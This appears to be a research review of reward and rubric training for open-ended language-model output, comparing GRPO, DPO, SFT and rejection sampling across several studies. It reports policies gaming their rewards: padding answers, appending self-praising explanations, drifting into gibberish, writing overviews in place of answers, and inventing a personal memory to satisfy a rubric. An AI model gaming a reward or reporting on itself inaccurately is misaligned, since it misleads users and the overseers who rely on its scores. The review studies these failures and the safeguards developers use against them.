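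Randomly dropping criteria during training left most of GPT-4o-mini's judging errors in place. Late in the 8B medical run without dropout, 40.4 per cent of all criteria were marked as met by GPT-4o-mini but as not met by the gold judge. Dropping about half the criteria lowered this share only to 37.2 per cent. Dropout makes each shortcut less reliable, but it gives no information about which criteria were wrongly marked as met.

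Writing new rules can remove a particular fault. Li, Chen and colleagues defined reward-hacking patterns in advance and hid them from GPT-5.4. These patterns appeared in 7.7 per cent of the starting model's writing, 14.7 per cent after training with fixed per-prompt rubrics and 6.5 per cent after training with EvoRS. This is good evidence that the new rules did more than delay those patterns, but the audit doesn't measure shortcuts that nobody listed.

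### Who checks the model that rewrites the criteria

A model that writes new criteria can introduce new errors. EvoRS guards against this by testing revisions on stored answers, and it can reject all of them. When Li, Chen and colleagues removed that option, the role-play score fell from 65.7 to 63.9. But GPT-5.4 determines what counts as a fault, and the judge model that supplies the training reward also scores the test answers, so a bias that both models share could go undetected.

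RubricArmor has more checks, but they are less independent than its division of roles suggests. In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes the attacks, judges their quality, repairs the rubric and reviews the repair. GPT-4.1-mini marks answers against the rubric, but it can't add requirements that Gemini missed.

RLAC has the clearest outside check, because its validator consults Wikipedia or runs code. To test how much RLAC depends on this check, Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. After training, 60.7 per cent of the model's claims were correct, compared with 61.9 per cent for the untrained model.

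## When reward training helps a strong model and when it harms it

A rising reward doesn't show that a model has improved, so a study has to compare the trained policy with other baselines. The obvious one is the starting model. Another is a model trained with SFT on the same material, because imitation alone might have brought the same gain. A third is simply sampling many answers and keeping the best-scoring ones. The comparison should use a measure that training never used, and for open-ended text the most convincing measure is which answers human readers prefer.

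Each of the open-ended studies here makes some of these comparisons. Most of their policies have 32 billion parameters or fewer, which is much smaller than the largest models in use.

### Research plans judged by experts

The best evidence of improvement comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, to write research plans. A language model had extracted 6,872 research goals from published machine-learning papers, each with a reference plan and ten requirements for a good plan. One goal was to design a system that keeps the documentation of software tools up to date, and the plan had to include a rule for deciding when to stop making changes.

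A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans. It received the requirements and the reference plan, while the policy received only the goal, so the grader could detect omissions that it might have made itself. A requirement counted as met only if the part of the plan that addressed it also satisfied seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus one point if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required tags. Training used GRPO with eight plans per goal and no KL penalty.

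Afterwards, 25 machine-learning experts compared the two models' plans for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question put to the experts | Trained model's plan preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0 |
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1 |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4 |
| Soundness | 72.5 |
| Clear to execute | 43.7 |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4 |

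The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. All three experts agreed on 33 of the goals, and they favored the trained model on 31 of those. If each expert had voted independently with a 70 per cent chance of choosing the trained model, they would have agreed on about 37 goals, 34 for the trained model and 3 against. The experts therefore tended to prefer the trained model, but they agreed on individual goals no more often than they would have by voting independently.

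The loss of feasibility had already appeared during training. Claude-4-Sonnet, whose grades did not affect the reward, rated the plans as less and less economical, while the training grader rated them as more so. The two graders' overall scores also diverged from about step 120, and the researchers used the version from step 100. Later plans had more superfluous detail, which may have led the training grader to score them too highly.

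Goel and colleagues compared reward training with SFT on a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with Claude-4-Sonnet marking the requirements.

| Plans | Requirements met (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0 |
| After SFT on the reference plans | 3.4 |
| The reference plans themselves | 24.1 |
| After GRPO, 4B grader, with KL penalty (100 steps) | 21.7 |
| After GRPO, 30B grader, with KL penalty (200 steps) | 23.3 |
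| After GRPO, 30B grader, no KL penalty (200 steps) | 29.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model worse, even though the reference plans met twice as many requirements as the model's own plans. The model copied their style, down to the first word, but started to miss requirements that the goal stated explicitly. The reference plans were vague summaries written by another language model, so this result doesn't show that SFT on expert plans would fail.

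Removing the KL penalty helped with the research plans, whereas in the medical study *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* a stronger penalty preserved most of the answers' appropriateness. The medical policies had raised their scores by adding more and more material. The 750-word limit on the research plans may have prevented this, but no run tested that explanation.

### Long texts, with and without a plan

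In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of several thousand words, using three rewards. The first checked whether the length fell within a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. The second came from a Bradley–Terry reward model for writing, trained on human preferences. The third checked the format and penalized near-identical paragraphs, which are an easy way to reach a target length. They normalized each reward within the group before averaging the advantages, so that length couldn't outweigh quality.

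The main test, Arena-Write, has 100 writing requests. A judge compares each answer with those of six other models. The results become Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. Some runs started from the original model and others from a version with extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mainly from books, reports and academic papers.

| Training | From the original model | After extra pretraining |
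|---|---|---|
| SFT | 964 | 971 |
| GRPO, writing directly | 668 | – |
| GRPO, planning before writing | 1,221 | 1,447 |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT only for the policies that plan first, although Wu, Bai and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. The policy that wrote directly was rated almost 300 points below the SFT model, which corresponds to losing about 85 per cent of comparisons. The SFT data, a mixture of chat conversations and long sample texts, also differed from the prompts used for GRPO. A fairer comparison would be with an SFT model that had learned to plan.

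They also argue that a stronger starting model gains more from reinforcement learning. The version with extra pretraining did end higher, but its rating was already above 1,000 before GRPO began, so GRPO added at most about 450 points. The policy that wrote directly gained about as much, rising from around 200 to 668. Part of the stronger model's head start also came from an earlier GRPO run, because the extra pretraining data included a small share of planning text written by that run's policy.

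The researchers built their writing reward model on Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the Arena-Write judge, so the judge and the reward model may share preferences. Three human annotators, a more independent check, preferred the final model's texts to those of DeepSeek-R1 and the much larger Qwen3-235B. This supports the recipe as a whole, but the annotators did not compare the final model with its own starting model or with the SFT versions, so their preferences can't separate the effect of GRPO from that of the pretraining.

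### The same rewards from two starting points

Alibaba's *Writing-Zero* applied two rewards to both the base model Qwen3-32B-Base and a model already prepared for writing with SFT. One was a scalar reward model used with ordinary GRPO, and the other was the pairwise reward described earlier.

The team scored the results on WritingBench and on 211 requests of its own. For its own test it used a separate reward model, which it had trained on preferences for those requests and found to agree well with people.

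| Starting model and reward | WritingBench | Team's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw predictor, no training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Raw predictor, scalar reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Raw predictor, pairwise reward | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| SFT model, no further training | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| SFT model, scalar reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| SFT model, pairwise reward | 8.68 | 3.93 |

On the team's test, training with the pairwise reward raised the raw predictor's score by 2.61 points and the SFT model's by 0.62, and both ended at nearly the same level. SFT alone could therefore have produced most of the raw predictor's gain.

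The scalar reward clearly improved the policy when training started from the SFT model, but when it started from the raw predictor, the policy drifted into largely unreadable gibberish. It also learned to append explanations of how well it had met the request. These made up about 22 per cent of its average length, compared with 4 per cent under the pairwise reward.

The gibberish-prone policy scored 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest score in the table. LongWriter-Zero's score of 8.69, just above Qwen3-235B's 8.68, is therefore weak evidence by itself.

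The scalar reward model agreed with the preferred choice on 64.7 per cent of pairs of creative texts, compared with 57.5 per cent for the pairwise model. Despite its higher accuracy, it trained the worse policy from both starting points. The runs also used different update methods, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

Human evaluators compared answers to 166 requests. They preferred the SFT model after training with the pairwise reward on 47 requests, preferred the same model before that training on 13, and had no preference on the other 106. This is good evidence that reward training can improve a model that has already been fine-tuned. Evaluators also preferred the pairwise-trained model to one trained with the scalar reward on 28 requests and the scalar-trained model on 18, with 120 ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven almost one time in five, so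 the human results don't establish that the pairwise method is better.

### Checklists and general reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison of rewards. For each of 130,000 user requests, the researchers sampled two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scored them. They kept the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most, then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). This is simpler than GRPO because the policy writes no new answers during training.

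For the checklist reward, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct turned each request into a list of yes-or-no questions and scored the response on each question 25 times, with code checking exact requirements where possible. Training with the other rewards used the same DPO procedure. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a response follows detailed instructions, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure win rates on general requests.

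| Training | IFEval, strict (%) | InFoBench (%) | FollowBench (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| SFT on the 72B model's answers | 64.1 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| DPO, Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| DPO, 72B judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| DPO, 72B judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

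The checklist was the only reward that lowered none of these scores, though it barely changed the strict IFEval score. On a looser measure that allows small formatting errors, IFEval rose from 75.0 to 77.3. The same 72B judge without a checklist lowered every score, so the improvement came from asking specific questions, not from the size of the judge.

The title overstates the results in the table. Training with Skywork's reward model gave slightly better results on Arena-Hard and much better results on AlpacaEval, but worse results on following detailed instructions. The better choice of reward depends on what users ask for. No people compared the trained models, so the general win rates depend on language-model judges.

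The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the checklists. They got the best results by collecting answers of varying quality, then having the 72B model list the ways an answer could fail. Checklists written from the request alone left the average IFEval score slightly below the starting model's (76.9 versus 77.3).

### Ten thousand rubrics and a more human voice

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with more than 10,000 rubrics but only about 5,000 training examples. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. That 5.2-point gain includes a 13-point rise on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing, and without Judgemark the average gain is 3.9 points. Creative Writing v3 rose from 77.8 to 81.9 and WritingBench from 75.7 to 80.1, while IFEval fell from 83.6 to 81.7. The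 main results compare the trained model with its starting model and with the larger DeepSeek-V3, but not with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples.

The rubrics also changed the model's voice. One rewards plain, restrained narration that is full of concrete detail and doesn't sound like an AI. In a published sample, a user asks when in its life the model has felt most alive, and the trained model recalls a moment when the wind dropped on a mountain. The rubric rewards a voice that feels authentic, and this invented memory helps create one. A reader would count this as an improvement if they wanted a short piece of fiction rather than an honest answer.

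### Do better starting models gain less?

The pairwise reward in *Writing-Zero* helped the better-prepared model less, but other results are mixed. The checklist study's method raised the raw Qwen2.5-7B from 38.8 to 51.7 per cent on FollowBench, a gain of 12.9 points, compared with 3.9 for the instruction-tuned version. SFT on ordinary conversations took the raw model higher, to 55.8. On Arena-Hard, however, the tuned model gained 3.3 points and the raw one lost 0.2.

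A low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain either. When Goel and colleagues repeated their training with other models, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.9 to 18.5 per cent of requirements met. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B both started at 12.0 per cent, but Gemma reached only 16.7 while Qwen reached 29.7.

*Autorubric* (2026) shows that the gain can be small when the starting model already does well. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 320 prompts, each with around seven expert-written criteria. The score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30. Answers became a third shorter, so the higher score didn't come from adding material. But the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, which tends to inflate the result, and the measure was again the rubric score. During training, the average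 score peaked at 0.825 in the third pass through the data and then declined.

A better model can also lose more from reward training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 8B model started with more appropriate answers than the 4B model and lost more points under the weighted rubric sum.

### Reward training against copying correct answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simple alternative to GRPO. The developer samples many answers, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared the two methods on a task that code can check completely. Each problem starts with a range of whole numbers, applies several filters and transformations, and asks for a result such as a count, a sum or a median. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw predictor.

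| Training on 73 selected problems | Correct on 300 new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 66.9 |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 77.8 |

Each trained result is an average of three runs. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for single-round rejection sampling on each set of problems, but only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of rejection sampling is unlikely to explain GRPO's 10.9-point lead. GRPO sampled more answers in this comparison, but it still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on other sets of problems where both methods had equal numbers of samples.

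Sampling from the updated policy in each of the later rounds recovered 3.2 points, or about 30 per cent of the gap. The rest of the gap could have several causes. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times rather than three, and it learned from wrong answers. Rejection sampling kept mostly easy problems, because the starting model solved those most often. In the version that mixed easy and hard problems, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers came from hard ones.

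This advantage may not carry over to open-ended text, where an answer that GRPO makes less likely may be acceptable. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 4B model gave more appropriate answers after SFT on selected answers than after any of the GRPO runs, though the selected answers came from a different source.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Chaudhry cites Yue and colleagues (2025) for the second view, that training sharpens the starting model's distribution without expanding what the model can do. One way to test this is to give the starting model many attempts at each problem. If any attempt is correct, training did not have to create the ability.

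GRPO made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. On 100 of the number problems, the starting model solved 98.0 per cent at least once in 64 attempts, and the GRPO policies solved 95.7 to 96.7 per cent. The share of single sampled attempts that were correct rose from 42.5 per cent to between 70.1 and 77.1 per cent.

This result agrees with the sharpening view but is a weak test of the alternative. The starting model failed on only two of the 100 problems, which left almost no room for a new ability to appear. The checker also checks only the final number, so some of the starting model's successes may have come from faulty reasoning. Harder problems that the starting model never solves would be a better test.

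Two controls, each run only once, show how much the correctness of the reward mattered. With a random reward, accuracy on the 300 problems fell from 67.3 to 47.7 per cent. With a reward just for stating a final answer before the length limit, it fell to 63.7 per cent, but the accuracy of single sampled attempts rose from 42.5 to 60.3 per cent. So part of an apparent improvement in a raw predictor's reasoning can come from learning to finish and state an answer.

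Greater reliability helps someone who asks a question only once, whichever view is right. The open-ended results also fit the idea that training makes existing abilities more reliable. Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may have drawn out planning abilities the model already had. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the starting model wrote much better medical answers when it could see the rubric.

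### Loss of variety

If training makes a model's answers more alike, extra attempts help less. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) measured this in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*. They trained DeepSeek-7B, a chat model, on school science questions, then tested it on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions from MMLU-STEM and on logic problems from BigBenchHard. The columns give the percentage of questions the model answers correctly in one attempt, and in at least one of five attempts.

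| Training | MMLU-STEM, one | MMLU-STEM, five | BigBenchHard, one | BigBenchHard, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.1 | 68.8 | 30.8 | 60.7 |
| GRPO, 16 answers per group | 41.6 | 63.6 | 30.8 | 53.4 |
| GRPO, 4 answers per group | 41.0 | 65.2 | 31.1 | 55.2 |
| The same, with a higher upper clipping bound | 40.3 | 68.2 | 31.0 | 59.7 |

After training, a single attempt succeeded about as often as before, but five attempts included a correct answer on fewer questions, so the policy must have repeated the same choices more often. Raising the upper clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.3 recovered most of the loss, which supports DAPO's account of how clipping reduces entropy. Some of the lost correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since five different guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right one.

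Stories need another measure because they have no right answer. A test could sample many stories for one prompt and count how often they share a plot, an opening or a character's name. The main evaluations of LongWriter-Zero and Writing-Zero score one text per request, so they can't detect a loss of variety. A reward for variety would have to compare the stories in a group with each other.

### Damage outside the trained task

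Ghosh and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters separately on mathematics, science questions and programming. They tested each model on other benchmarks in the same field and counted the comparisons in which the GRPO-trained model beat the starting model.

| Field | Comparisons improved |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 58 of 72 |
| Science and logic, multiple choice | 28 of 72 |
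| Programming | 17 of 36 |

These tasks all have checkable answers, yet training on one set of problems often failed to help on similar ones. The clearest regression was in Nemotron-Mini-4B-Instruct after training on programming. Its single-attempt success rate fell from 8.8 to 6.3 per cent on APPS, a set of introductory programming problems, and from 3.3 to 2.3 per cent on Codeforces problems.

The researchers then limited training to the model's first and last two layers, which raised the APPS result to 10.1 per cent. Another version, which doubled the weight of the reward for correct code and trained only certain parts of the network, reached 11.8 per cent. The Codeforces result stayed slightly below the starting model's. The damage on APPS therefore came from the training settings rather than from GRPO itself. But the researchers chose these fixes after the first results and tested them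 on the same benchmarks, so they may work less well elsewhere.

Less evidence exists on how training on open-ended text affects unrelated abilities. Huang and colleagues report that their rubric training preserved general knowledge and reasoning. Scores on the AIME mathematics competition rose by 4.1 points on the 2024 problems and 0.8 on the 2025 problems. Each set has only 30 problems, so the larger gain is little more than one extra problem solved. The results rule out a collapse in mathematics but don't establish an improvement.

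They found that training on strict instructions and creative tasks together often lowered overall performance, which they call a "seesaw effect". They therefore trained on instructions first and on creative and emotional tasks later. Their IFEval score still fell, and they don't present this order as a definitive solution.

Reward training in one field can also help a model in others. Goel and colleagues trained a policy on medical research goals, and its machine-learning plans improved by 15 per cent in relative terms and its plans in other sciences by 17.5 per cent, according to three language-model judges. This training included no machine-learning goals, so the policy probably learned general planning habits, such as being specific and checking for flaws.

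SFT on another model's text did more harm than reward training in two of these studies. It made the small planning model worse and sharply lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, where all the reward-based versions stayed near or above the starting level. This may be because reward training changes the probabilities of answers the model already writes, whereas SFT trains it to imitate another model's answers. Neither study tested this.

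### How developers contain the problem

Teams at several companies have added safeguards after a policy exploited its reward. Huang and colleagues, some of them at Ant Group, looked through early runs for answers with suspiciously high scores, listed the tricks they found and wrote a separate rubric to catch them. An answer that fails this rubric can lose all its other points. The researchers report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer.

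In the checklist study, some policies learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The study added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly and omit unnecessary material. A similar criterion also helped in the medical experiments.

Goel and colleagues found that models small enough to run on their own machines graded plans too generously. They made the grader list a plan's weaknesses before grading any requirement, which made it stricter and brought its grades closer to Claude-4-Sonnet's. Plans also grew much longer in early runs, so the researchers set the 750-word limit.

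DeepSeek's developers used a blunter safeguard, restricting preference rewards to the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's training. Each of these measures addresses a fault that someone had already seen. Goel and colleagues found the point where their policy stopped improving by using a grader stronger than the policy itself. They point out that a developer training a frontier model has no stronger grader and would need human experts for this step.

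### The main studies side by side

The table includes earlier studies for comparison. A pairwise reward compares the policy's answers only with each other, so its average can't show progress. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Study | Reward | Starting model | Change in the trained score | Change in a separate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Rubric, marked by a copy of the starting model | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Kept rising | Experts preferred the trained model in 70% of comparisons |
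| *Writing-Zero* | Pairwise reward model | Alibaba's SFT writing model | – | Human evaluators: 47 wins, 13 losses, 106 ties |
| Li, Lei and colleagues | Pairwise reward model | 72B Qwen after SFT | – | Annotators preferred the trained model in 72.4% of comparisons |
| Wu, Bai and colleagues | Length, writing and format | Qwen2.5-32B after extra pretraining | Rose | Elo rating from just over 1,000 to 1,447 |
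| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | Checklist, with DPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | Arena-Hard from 51.3% to 54.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | More than 10,000 rubrics | Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | Average of seven benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5 |
| *Autorubric* | Expert-written rubrics | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.774 to 0.825 | – |
| *Writing-Zero* | Scalar reward model | Qwen3-32B-Base | – | Team's own test from 1.23 to 2.83, with much unreadable text |
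| Pyatkin and colleagues | Constraints checked by code | Tülu 3 8B | IFEval from 81.1 to 92.2 | AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5 to 21.3 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medical rubric, strong judge | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts | Judges without it preferred the starting model on 78.4% |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Medical rubric, weighted sum | Qwen3-4B | Coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 | Appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 |
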